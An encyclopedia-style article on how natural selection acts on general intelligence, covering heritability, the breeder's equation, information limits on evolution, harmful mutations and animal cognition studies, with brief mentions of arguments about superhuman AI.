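# Natural selection for general intelligence: how fast cognitive ability evolves, and whether the reasoning applies to AI

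## General intelligence, inheritance and natural selection

Natural selection acts on general intelligence when individuals of higher cognitive ability leave more or fewer offspring than others, and the offspring inherit part of the difference in ability. Its study combines psychometrics (the study of mental testing), evolutionary biology and quantitative genetics, the statistics of traits that many genes influence. Researchers use evidence from wild animals, fossil skulls, DNA from ancient skeletons and the family sizes of living people. They disagree about whether selection has favoured higher ability in general or only at some times and places, and about how fast it can change a population's average. Writers on artificial intelligence also cite human evolution as evidence about how readily an optimising process can produce general ability.

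### What intelligence tests measure

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in all of them, including studies originally claimed to show no general factor.

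Factor analysis condenses such a table of correlations into a few underlying scores. General intelligence, or g, is the score common to all the tests. It accounts for about 40% of the differences in performance when a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, from skills specific to one test, and from measurement error. An IQ score is an estimate of g, scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points. The choice of tests matters little, since two very different batteries rank the same people in much the same order. Nothing in factor analysis forces the tests to correlate positively, so Deary and colleagues rightly reject the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument in *The Mismeasure of Man* that g was an unavoidable product of the mathematics.

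Nobody knows what produces the correlations. Proposed causes have included brain size, working memory and mental speed. The psychologist David Geary has proposed the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, but *Déjà vu All Over Again* (2020) counters that this would not explain differences among healthy people who are not old. There may be no single cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that one general factor in the data does not imply one general module in the brain. A factor can be a real quantity that causes the test scores, as temperature causes the readings of several poor thermometers, or only a summary of them, as an economic index summarises the fortunes of many companies without causing them.

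Two explanations do without a common cause. On the sampling theory, which the psychologist Godfrey Thomson put forward in 1916, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap makes the scores correlate. On the mutualism theory of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities help one another to grow during childhood, as language helps reasoning and reasoning helps language. They adapt an equation from ecology:

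dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a child's level in ability i, aᵢ is the rate at which that ability grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly each other ability j boosts the growth of ability i. The limits differ from person to person but do not correlate across abilities, so the model contains no common source of differences. All the abilities still end up positively correlated. If every interaction has the same strength, the model implies the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so the covariances alone cannot show which model is right. Gignac objects that g is already stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism should build the correlations up gradually. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

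Selection can act on g whether or not any of this is settled. It matters more that genes that raise one ability tend, to some extent, to raise others. Deary and colleagues cite a genetic analysis of seven tests in which a general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance, ranging from 9% for one test to 95% for another. Selection for one ability would therefore tend to raise others too, some far more than others. Researchers have also looked for general factors in other species, as in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024), and in the benchmark scores of AI systems.

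### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reproduces two versions of them. In the 1978 version, individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they do other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The 1970 version requires instead that fitness itself be heritable. Fitness here means how many offspring an individual contributes to the next generation, relative to the population average. If the average is two children, a person with three has a fitness of 1.5.

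According to Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, cognition will evolve by natural selection if individuals differ in cognitive performance, if they inherit some of the difference, and if the difference affects survival or reproduction in their environment. Human IQ scores vary, and twin, family and DNA studies all show that part of the variation is heritable. It is less certain that the variation affects reproduction.

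Even when all the conditions hold, average ability need not rise. Lewontin's wording doesn't specify the direction of selection, so less able individuals may have more offspring. Directional selection consistently raises or lowers the average. Under stabilising selection, individuals in the middle of the range leave the most offspring, and the average can stay the same even though selection acts in every generation.

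### Heritability, polygenic scores and direct genetic effects

Suppose the adults in a town take a reasoning test, and their scores have an SD of 15 points and so a variance (the SD squared) of 225. If additive genetic differences, in which each copy of a variant adds or subtracts a fixed amount, account for 90 of the 225, the heritability of the score in this town is 90/225, or 0.4. This figure describes differences among these people in these surroundings, not the share of any one person's score that comes from genes. If the town made its schools more equal, and the variance from other causes fell from 135 to 60, heritability would rise to 90/150, or 0.6, with no change in anybody's DNA.

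To find the variants responsible, geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which they test variants across the genome one at a time to see whether people with more copies score higher. Suppose the town's GWAS finds two, A and B. Each copy of A goes with 2 extra points and each copy of B with 1. A polygenic score adds these up, so a person with one copy of A and two of B gets 4, and a person with a single copy of B gets 1.

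Real traits involve far more variants with far smaller effects. The first genome-wide association study of intelligence on more than 3,000 people, in 2011, identified no variants. Geneticists needed samples of over 200,000 to find hundreds of relevant regions of the genome in 2018. Polygenic scores from the 2018 studies predicted 4–7% of the differences in test performance among people who weren't in those studies, and a further study reached 10.6%. According to Deary and colleagues, the scores predict test performance about as well as parents' social and economic position does, which is too weak to be practically useful for judging an individual.

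A GWAS association may not reflect anything the variant does to the person who carries it. Suppose variant A has no effect on reasoning but is common in the north of the town, where the schools are better. The GWAS will still associate it with a 2-point difference. Geneticists call this population stratification, in which ancestry and environment vary together and produce a false association. Variant B might act partly through parents. If adults who carry it read more to their children, the children will score higher whether or not they inherit B, and that part of the association is an indirect genetic effect.

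Comparisons within families can separate these influences. A parent with one copy of B passes it to each child with a probability of one half, so siblings can differ in B even though they have the same parents and, usually, the same home and district. If siblings with the extra copy score 0.6 points higher on average, the direct genetic effect of B is 0.6 points, and the other 0.4 points of its GWAS association come from elsewhere. For A, the difference between siblings is zero. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, write the relation as β = δ + α, where β is the effect that an ordinary GWAS estimates, δ is the direct effect, and α is everything else that links the parents' genes to the child's trait. Their method adds the parents' genotypes to the analysis and infers missing ones from relatives.

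They applied it to 34 traits. The common variants they measured accounted for about 14% of the differences between people in educational attainment on ordinary GWAS estimates, and about 7% on direct effects alone. They attribute the gap mainly to assortative mating, the tendency of people to choose partners like themselves. For cognitive performance both figures were about 19%, although an earlier comparison of siblings by Howe and colleagues had found 24% and 14%. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* reports that the predictive effect of polygenic scores for occupational status shrank by more than half among siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, with similar falls for education and income. Education matters here because geneticists often use it as a stand-in for intelligence, and the two have a genetic correlation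 of 0.7 to 0.8.

Such errors can create a false trend in studies of selection. Suppose that northerners in the invented town have larger families because land is cheaper there. Variant A will become more common and the town's average polygenic score will rise, even though A has no effect on reasoning. A score built from direct effects would give A a weight of zero, so the spread of A would not raise it.

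### How the environment moves a heritable average

Heritability describes differences within a population and doesn't limit how far the whole population can shift. If better food and schooling added 10 points to every score in the town, people would rank in the same order, heritability would still be 0.4, and no genetic variant would have become more or less common.

Something like this happened in the middle decades of the twentieth century. The political scientist James Flynn showed that test scores rose from generation to generation, while the heritability of scores within each generation was unaffected. Deary and colleagues regard the causes of this "Flynn effect" as still mysterious. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) documents a rise in Austria between 2005 and 2018, about half a human generation and much too short a time for selection to explain it. The correlations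 among the tests weakened over the same years, so the gain may not have been in g itself. A rise in a population's scores is therefore poor evidence that selection has favoured ability. It is also poor evidence against a genetic decline, because an improving environment can hide one.

### Success, offspring and gene frequencies

Discussions of intelligence and selection often fail to distinguish whether cognitive ability helps people do well in life, whether it leads them to have more children, and whether the genes that contribute to it are becoming more common.

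There is strong evidence that more intelligent people tend to do better in life. Test scores at about age 11 correlate with later examination results, in some studies as highly as 0.8, and intelligence is among the better predictors of job performance. Deary and colleagues also report that an advantage of one SD in youth goes with a 20–25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. But these outcomes don't measure evolutionary fitness. Many of the deaths, such as those from heart disease or dementia, come after people have had their children, and a good career may go with a large family in one society and a small one in another. Cauchoix and Chaine likewise write that human intelligence goes with school achievement, job performance, health and survival, "but not necessarily actual fitness", by which they mean the number of offspring who themselves reproduce.

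Having more offspring also does not guarantee that the genes spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha showed that a trait can run in families and go with more children without evolving, because the parents who have many children may not be the ones whose children resemble them. For example, in a group of 100 parents, ignoring mating for simplicity, ten might score high because of their genes and have two children each, who also score high. Another ten might score high because of expensive tutoring and have four children each, who score at the average. The other eighty score at the average and have two children each, who do the same. High scorers then have three children on average, against two for everyone else, and their children score above the norm. Yet the share of people with the high-scoring genes falls slightly, from 10 in 100 to 20 in 220. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,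 Okasha's remedy is to require a positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent has and the average trait value of those offspring.

Genetic variants that raise cognitive ability can also spread when ability does not affect reproduction. Chance and migration change how common variants are, and most variants have more than one effect. Those associated with higher test scores are also associated, on average, with longer life and a slightly higher likelihood of autism and anorexia, so selection on any of those traits would change the frequency of these variants. A comparison of family sizes by IQ therefore cannot establish that the variants are becoming more or less common, and a series of ancient genomes that shows such a change does not identify its cause.

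### Why the rate matters for the long-term future

In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains. He also argued that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, and that this limit is not fixed. If he is right, even a slow change in average ability would matter over thousands of years.

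In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Nick Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are the best fitted for it. This implies that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), doubts this and suspects that intelligence may run into a wall of rapidly growing complexity. Such a wall might also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

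*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses human evolution to answer the objection that engineers cannot build what they do not understand. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its measured error, does not require engineers to understand intelligence either. This is a fair reply, but it has no bearing on how fast either process produces intelligence.

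Bostrom's remark depends on how fast selection acts. A species that crossed the threshold for civilisation will still be near it only if selection since then has been slow or has pushed in no steady direction. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, or 400 generations of 25 years. A steady gain of 0.01 SD per generation would have added 4 SD since then, or 60 IQ points; a gain of 0.001 SD would have added 6 points.

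## How fast selection can move an average

Average cognitive ability can rise by 0.01 SD per generation if the people who have children score only slightly higher, on average, than everyone else. At that rate, it would have risen by 60 IQ points since farming began. Plant and animal breeders calculate such gains by multiplying the strength of selection by heritability.

### The breeder's equation

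A person's test score can be written as P = A + E, where A is the additive genetic value (the summed effects of the variants the person carries) and E is everything else, such as schooling, illness and luck on the day of the test. All three are measured as distances from the population average. Heritability, h², is the variance of A divided by the variance of P. If A and E are unrelated, the best estimate of a person's A is h² times P. With a heritability of 0.5, people who score 10 points above average have genetic values about 5 points above average, and the other 5 points come from E.

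A child receives a random half of each parent's variants, so its expected genetic value is the average of its parents' values. Parents do not pass on E through their DNA. Now average the scores of all parents, counting each parent once for every child. The distance of this figure from the population average is the selection differential, S. The parents' genetic values average h²S, and so do their children's. If the environment stays the same, the average score therefore changes by

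R = h²S

where R is the response to selection.

Suppose heritability is 0.5 and parents average 1 IQ point below the population. The next generation's average falls by half a point, or 0.033 SD. Now suppose instead that only people in the upper half of the IQ distribution had children, and each had the same number. The upper half of a normal distribution averages about 0.8 SD (√(2/π)) above the mean, so S would be 12 points and the next generation would gain about 6 points, or 0.4 SD. A gain of 0.01 SD needs an S of only 0.3 points.

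S can be this large even when ability explains very little of the variation in family size. In SDs of ability, S equals the correlation between ability and number of children, times the SD of family size, divided by average family size. If families average two children with an SD of 1.4, a correlation of −0.1 gives an S of −0.07 SD, or about −1 IQ point. Ability then explains 1% of the variation in family size.

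### When the score and the genes part company

The breeder's equation assumes that ability itself, and not something that merely goes along with it, accounts for the differences in family size. The geneticists Alan Robertson, in 1966, and George Price, in 1970, derived a form that does not need this assumption:

ΔĀ = cov(w, A)

Here w is fitness, again relative to the population average, and ΔĀ is the change in the average genetic value. An adult with twice the average number of children counts twice in the next generation, so the children's average is the average of wA over all adults. The change is this average minus the adults' average of A. Because w averages 1, the adults' average of A equals the average of w times the average of A, so the change is by definition the covariance of w and A. Price's full equation adds a term for cases where children's genetic values differ systematically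 from their parents', as when new mutations lower them.

S is the covariance of w with the score, P. If genes influence family size only through the score, and fitness changes linearly with the score, then cov(w, A) is h² times cov(w, P), and the breeder's equation follows.

The two formulas can disagree even about the direction of change. In the earlier example of 100 parents, ten scored high because of their genes and ten because of tutoring. The tutored ten had four children each, and everyone else had two. High scorers are 20% of the adults but 27% when counted by their children, so S is about 7 percentage points. Half of the high scorers carry the high-scoring genes and nobody else does, which gives a multiplier of 0.5. The breeder's equation predicts that carriers will rise from 10% to nearly 14%, but they actually fall to 9%, as the Robertson–Price formula predicts.

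### How heritable cognitive ability is

Both formulas require an estimate of the additive genetic variance, and different methods give very different figures for cognitive ability. Twin studies give the highest. Identical twins have the same genetic variants, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of those that differ between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, the usual estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly from childhood to young adulthood* (Haworth et al., 2010) pooled 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated heritability at 41% at age nine, 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen.

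Geneticists can also study unrelated people. Some pairs share slightly more common genetic variants than others, and if those pairs also have slightly more similar scores, common variants must be associated with part of the variation in scores. The first estimates of that share for intelligence, made in 2011 from about 3,500 people, were 40% for tests of knowledge and 51% for tests of reasoning. Larger samples have since given about 20–25%. For direct genetic effects alone, Tan and colleagues estimated 19% and Howe and colleagues estimated 14%.

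Rare variants might account for part of the gap, because ordinary genetic studies cover only common ones. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein and colleagues, 2025) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, including variants as rare as one in 10,000 chromosomes. Averaged over 34 traits and diseases, common and rare variants together accounted for about 88% of the heritability inferred from relatives in the same database, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. This is good evidence that little heritability is missing for many traits, but we can't infer the figure for intelligence from an average over traits as different as height and blood pressure.

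Daniel Malawsky and colleagues studied how common and rare genetic variants relate to IQ in British children tested at ages four, eight and sixteen. According to the *Peer Review File* for their study, the association between IQ and polygenic scores, which combine the effects of many common variants, shrank substantially once the analysis included the parents' genes. The association with rare damaging variants did not. One reviewer found this odd, since any effect of parents' genes on the home should appear with both kinds of variant. Assortative mating may explain the difference, because it links many common variants across the genome. The same reviewer thought the study's heritability estimates were quite high and warned that other methods often give lower ones. Another objected that polygenic scores and counts of rare variants measure such different things that they may not be comparable.

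Twin estimates may be too high if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. They can also include the effects of particular combinations of variants, which identical twins share in full but parents do not reliably pass on. Assortative mating lowers twin estimates by making fraternal twins genetically more alike. DNA estimates may be too low because they omit rare variants and because many come from quick tests, where measurement error reduces the heritability of the scores. The UK Biobank's reasoning test, for example, has thirteen questions and a two-minute limit. The correct heritability of adult g for the breeder's equation is probably between the within-family and twin estimates.

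| Heritability | Response if parents average 1 point below the population | Response if only the upper half has children |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (siblings, common variants only) | −0.14 points (−0.009 SD) | +1.7 points (+0.11 SD) |
| 0.50 | −0.50 points (−0.033 SD) | +6.0 points (+0.40 SD) |
| 0.66 (twins at age seventeen) | −0.66 points (−0.044 SD) | +7.9 points (+0.53 SD) |

The dispute over heritability changes the predicted rate by a factor of less than five. The two examples of selection in the table differ by a factor of twelve, so an error in S can easily change the predicted rate more than an error in heritability does.

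### Why predictions fail in the wild

Wild populations often fail to change as the breeder's equation predicts. *Antler size in red deer* (Kruuk et al., 2002) analysed nearly thirty years of records from a wild population. Stags with bigger antlers fathered more calves, and the heritability of antler weight was 0.33. With selection measured at 0.44 SD, antler size should have risen by about 0.15 SD per generation, but it showed no such increase, and stags with genes for bigger antlers did not have more calves. Well-fed stags probably grow bigger antlers and also win more fights, so food could explain the whole association between antler size and number of calves. Childhood nutrition might similarly increase both a person's test score and the number of children they raise, without any change in the genes.

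Genes that affect several traits can also hold a population back. Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation in 1979 to deal with many traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

In the equation Δz̄ = Gβ, Δz̄ lists the changes in the traits' averages, β lists the selection on each trait with the others held constant, and G is a table of the traits' additive genetic variances and covariances. For two traits, the change in the first is G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂. Suppose genes for higher ability tend to slow maturation. Ability and speed of maturation each have a genetic variance of 0.5, in units of squared SDs, and their covariance is −0.3. An extra SD of ability raises fitness by 5%, and an extra SD of speed raises it by 10%. Average ability then changes by 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.10, a fall of 0.005 SD per generation, even though abler individuals have more offspring than others who mature at the same speed.

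Selection can also change direction. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, Peter and Rosemary Grant found that a drought in 1977 favoured finches with large beaks, which could crack the hard seeds that remained. After very heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and smaller beaks did better. If selection raised a trait by 0.1 SD in each of ten generations and lowered it by 0.09 SD in each of the next ten, the net gain would average 0.005 SD per generation. A slow long-term trend is therefore compatible with strong selection in most generations.

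Under stabilising selection so severe that nobody more than 1 SD from the average had children, about a third of the population would leave no descendants, but the selection differential (S) would be zero. Cognitive ability might be under stabilising selection because a large brain uses a great deal of energy and takes a long time to grow. Average ability would then rise only if its benefits increased or its drawbacks shrank.

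### Limits counted in deaths and in bits

Several biologists have looked for an upper limit on the speed of evolution that would apply to any trait. J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that for one variant to replace another throughout a population, carriers of the old variant must die or fail to reproduce. The total number who do so over all generations depends mainly on how rare the new variant is at the start and hardly on how strongly selection favours it. Haldane took 30 times the population size as a typical total. If this selection removes a tenth of the population each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. At that rate, the human and chimpanzee lines could each have made about 1,200 replacements in the 350,000 or so generations since they separated.

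Haldane's critics objected that he counted a separate set of deaths for each replacement of one genetic variant by another. When individuals compete for a limited number of places, a loser may carry the worse variant at hundreds of positions in the genome, so a single failure to survive or reproduce selects against all those variants at once.

Motoo Kimura restated the argument in terms of information in 1961. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If half the population fails to reproduce in each generation, and none of those that fail carries a new variant, the variant's share doubles. It goes from one individual in 1,024 to everyone in ten generations, a total of ten bits at one bit per generation. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of parents with 16 children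 in a population of constant size. All but two of the children must fail to reproduce, which corresponds to three bits of selection. Yudkowsky also calculated an upper limit of 25 megabytes on the information in the human genome, but *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that computer simulations contradicted it.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit, which he first derived in a 1995 paper of the same name. It applies to "genetic information in the phenotype", a measure of how precisely a species' genes specify its observable features. A species has one bit more of this information if everyone has blue eyes than if half have blue eyes and half brown. Halving the spread of weights also adds one bit. If a pair has N offspring on average, the information can grow over the long run by no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation,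 or one bit for N = 4. This limit applies to the total across all the species' organs and behaviours.

Under these definitions, average ability could rise without changing the information, as long as the spread stayed the same. Worden's limit therefore restricts how fast selection can build new design, but not R in the breeder's equation.

The often-quoted limit of 5 kilobytes on the design difference between human and chimpanzee brains comes from a later application of the 1995 result. In *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, Worden allows the brain at most 0.1 bits per generation. Over 350,000 generations, that is 35,000 bits, or about 4.4 kilobytes, compared with at least 100 kilobytes for the whole design of the brain. The limit depends on how much of selection is assumed to act on the brain, and in 2022 Worden offered a tenth of a bit per generation only as an illustration.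 At one bit per generation, the limit would be 44 kilobytes.

### Recombination and weak selection

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. His model gives each individual a genome of G positions, or bits, each good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good ones. Parents produce twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. In a random population, the number of good bits has an SD of √G/2. As in the upper-half example, removing the lower half raises the average by 0.8 SD, or 0.4√G bits. Recombination, which mixes two parents' genomes in their offspring, restores much of the spread, so the next generation can make a similar gain. With a genome of 100 million bits, the gain is about 4,000 bits per generation. Without recombination, when mutation alone supplies new variation, the gain is only about one bit per generation.

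Worden replies that effects on fitness do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell depends on every enzyme, so the enzymes' contributions multiply, and a protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from its parts. He also objects that no biologist can tell which positions in a genome are "good". His objection about enzymes is weak where effects are small, because 1.01 × 1.01 is almost 1 + 0.01 + 0.01. Proteins and organs support him better, since the value of one change may depend entirely on others.

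*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) illustrates how much interactions between genome positions can limit selection. It uses a standard model in which a population accepts one beneficial mutation after another until no single change can improve it. In a genome of 5 million positions with no interactions, selection eventually finds the best sequence, changing about three-quarters of a random starting genome. If every position affects the value of all the others, the population gets stuck after about 17 mutations. Real organisms presumably lie between these extremes.

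In Worden's own worked example, an innovation worth 40 bits raises fitness by 20% and evolves in ten stages of 4 bits. Each stage gives a 2% advantage and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so all ten take 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. He finds no way for sex to speed this up. But Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) point out in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* that beneficial mutations can arise in different individuals and come together later if the individuals exchange genes. If Worden's ten stages were independent, they could all spread at once in roughly 130 generations. They would have to spread one after another only if each stage were useless without the one before.

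The most general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the probabilities of different outcomes with selection, ψ, and without it, φ, and measure information as

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

D is zero if selection makes no difference, and it can grow by at most kNC per generation. N is the population size, k is 2 if selection acts on both parents of each individual, and C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. The limit holds for any pattern of mutation, recombination and selection, and is about N times higher than the early limits.

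A population can approach this limit only when selection on each variant is weak. A new variant carried by one of N individuals has a 1/N chance of spreading to everyone by luck. To make its spread certain, selection would have to stop every other individual from reproducing, and would gain only one bit per unit of cost. Slightly improving the variant's chances gains up to N bits per unit, because little of the selection goes into making it spread faster than necessary. For an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues calculate that this rate could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they think evolution is unlikely to have achieved it, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains. Over 350,000 generations, the limit is 26 megabytes for the whole organism,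 thousands of times Worden's limit for the brain, though neither figure is an estimate of what evolution built.

Cognitive ability is a good candidate for such efficient selection, because thousands of variants with tiny effects influence it. In one of the simulations by Hledík and colleagues, selection acts on a trait that depends on 1,000 positions. It adds less than a tenth of a bit at each position, but together they hold 88 bits with very little selection. On the same measure, moving a normally distributed trait by 1 SD while its spread stays the same takes only 1/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72. The information limits therefore barely restrict changes in average ability, which depend much more on the selection differential and on how much genetic variation the population has.

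### Existing variation and new design

Selection can move a population's average far using variants the population already has. Suppose a trait depends on 1,000 positions of equal effect, and a typical individual has the better variant at half of them. The average score is then 500 and the SD about 16. An individual with the better variant everywhere would score 1,000, or 32 SD above the average. No such individual exists, since the chance of one is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but recombination and repeated selection could move the population in that direction without new mutations. Breeders rely on this existing variation when they select laboratory animals. Real traits would probably not respond so evenly over such a distance, because extreme combinations of variants could have harmful effects not seen in ordinary individuals.

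Selection takes much longer when it has to wait for new mutations. Any given position in human DNA mutates about 1.2 times per 100 million copies each generation. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies, so a particular mutation turns up about once in 4,000 generations. Most new mutations, even beneficial ones, disappear by chance. One that raises fitness by 1% survives about 2% of the time, so the wait for one that survives is about 200,000 generations, or 5 million years. The wait is shorter if many different mutations would have the same effect, and longer if several have to occur together before any of them is useful.

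Worden concludes that the human brain grew mainly by repeating circuits that other primates already had. He rejects a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that the capacity for grammar arose in a single event within the last 200,000 years, but his own figures don't justify rejecting it. He calculates that an event needing 24 bits of new design had a 1 in 2,000 chance in a population of about 8,000. That is the chance in a single generation, and 200,000 years contain 8,000 generations, so such an event could well have happened. Even the single-generation chance is far above one in a billion, the level below which he says theorists can safely dismiss an event. His more general claim that new design accumulates slowly does not depend on this example.

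### Harmful mutations

Selection also has to remove harmful new mutations. Every child has roughly 45 to 60 mutations that neither parent carried, and more of them do harm than good. Selection removes the worst quickly and the mild ones slowly, so each kind settles at the frequency where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene. If it reduces its carriers' offspring by 10%, it settles at a frequency of about 1 in 10,000. If it reduces them by 1%, it settles at about 1 in 1,000. If selection weakened, harmful variants would slowly become more common and average ability could fall, even if able people had as many children as everyone else.

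The American biochemist Gerald Crabtree argued in *Our Fragile Intellect* (2012) that human intelligence has been declining for thousands of years. He estimated that normal intellectual function depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes, many of them so interdependent that damage to one can impair the whole system. In his view, hunter-gatherers who made bad decisions died, whereas farming and cities protected people from their mistakes. He thought that intelligence had peaked between 2,000 and 6,000 years ago, and that people had since acquired a harmful mutation in these genes every 20 to 50 generations, which amounts to at least two in the last 3,000 years.

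The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell replied that natural selection can still remove mutations that significantly impair intelligence. Robin Dunbar, an anthropologist, argued that social life had driven the growth of the human brain and was as demanding as ever. The geneticist Steve Jones complained that Crabtree had no data. Crabtree admitted this, and said tests of living people could not reveal such a slow decline. He attributed the Flynn effect, which seems to contradict him, to better health and education.

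Some evidence supports part of Crabtree's case. Among the children Malawsky and colleagues studied, those with more rare damaging variants had lower IQ scores. The association was weaker at later ages, although a reviewer in the *Peer Review File* suspected that the most affected children had dropped out of the study. But Crabtree's comparison with a chain weakens his argument. A mutation that breaks the chain causes intellectual disability, and people with severe disabilities seldom have children, so such mutations can't accumulate over many generations.

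Mutations with mild effects can accumulate more easily, but weak selection for ability would offset them. Suppose each of Crabtree's mutations lowered IQ by one point and selection removed none of them. With one mutation every 20 to 50 generations, the average would fall by 0.02–0.05 points per generation, or 0.001–0.003 SD. With a heritability of 0.5, parents would need to average only 0.04–0.1 points above the population to cancel the fall. Hledík and colleagues note that selection can hold a trait far from where mutation alone would take it by slightly reducing the frequency of thousands of weakly harmful variants, even if it can't eliminate any of them. Crabtree can be right only if selection for ability has almost disappeared since farming began, or has turned against ability.

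## Whether cleverer animals leave more offspring

Biologists look for selection on cognitive ability in the wild by catching animals, giving them puzzles or memory tests, releasing them, and recording how long they live or how many young they raise. Most of these comparisons show no clear link between test performance and survival or reproduction. Where there is a link, the better performers have usually lived longer or raised more young. But the studies are generally too small to detect a change of 0.01 SD per generation, so average ability could be rising or falling at that rate in many species without anyone noticing.

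### One general ability or many skills

Selection for one skill improves other skills only to the extent that the same genes affect both. Suppose selection improves a bird's memory for places by 0.05 SD per generation, and that problem-solving is equally heritable. Problem-solving will improve by 0.04 SD per generation if its genetic correlation with memory for places is 0.8, but by only 0.005 SD if the correlation is 0.1. Estimating genetic correlations requires many related animals, so most researchers instead test whether individuals who do well on one test also do well on others.

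People who do well on one cognitive task tend to do well on others. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) cites studies of mice in which a general factor accounted for 23–44% of the differences in performance, much as g does in people. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009), cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, were given a large set of tasks, and those that did well on some tended to do well on others. Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs, pigeons and a few other birds.

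Other results conflict with these. A standard set of tests showed a general factor in one population of captive chimpanzees but not in another. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) reports that Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays that learn a task quickly tend to be slower to relearn it when the rule changes. Flaim (2020) reviewed the sets of tests given to animals and found the results inconsistent.

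Even the positive results are hard to interpret. Researchers usually combine the test scores into a principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. By a common rule, an animal has a general factor if every test contributes positively to the first component and the component accounts for more than 30% of the variation. If each pair of k tests correlates at r, its share is

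[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

Five tests that correlate at 0.25 give 40%, the human figure. But three tests that do not correlate at all give 33%, which is above the threshold, and a quarter of the time all three will contribute in the same direction by chance. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that such methods can mislead when researchers misapply them. They prefer models that keep the abilities separate and account for which animals are related. In their example, these models showed genetic associations between abilities that the usual method would have hidden.

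Animals can also do consistently well on cognitive tests for reasons other than intelligence. Zebra finches performed consistently across three kinds of learning, but *Individual differences in zebra finch cognition* notes that motivation may be the common cause. A hungry bird may work harder at every task that offers food. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, note that scores may also correlate only because several tests depend on one narrow mechanism, such as learning that a colour goes with a reward.

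Unreliable tests have the opposite effect and can hide a real general factor. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, found no positive correlations across four tasks in grey mouse lemurs, a primate from Madagascar. They also retested some of the animals to measure repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It was 0.035 for problem-solving and 0.21 for spatial memory. Even if a single ability lies behind both scores, their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their repeatabilities, which here is 0.09. Each retest covered only about 20 animals, so the repeatabilities are uncertain, but the lack of positive correlations is still only weak evidence against general intelligence in lemurs.

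### Comparisons between species

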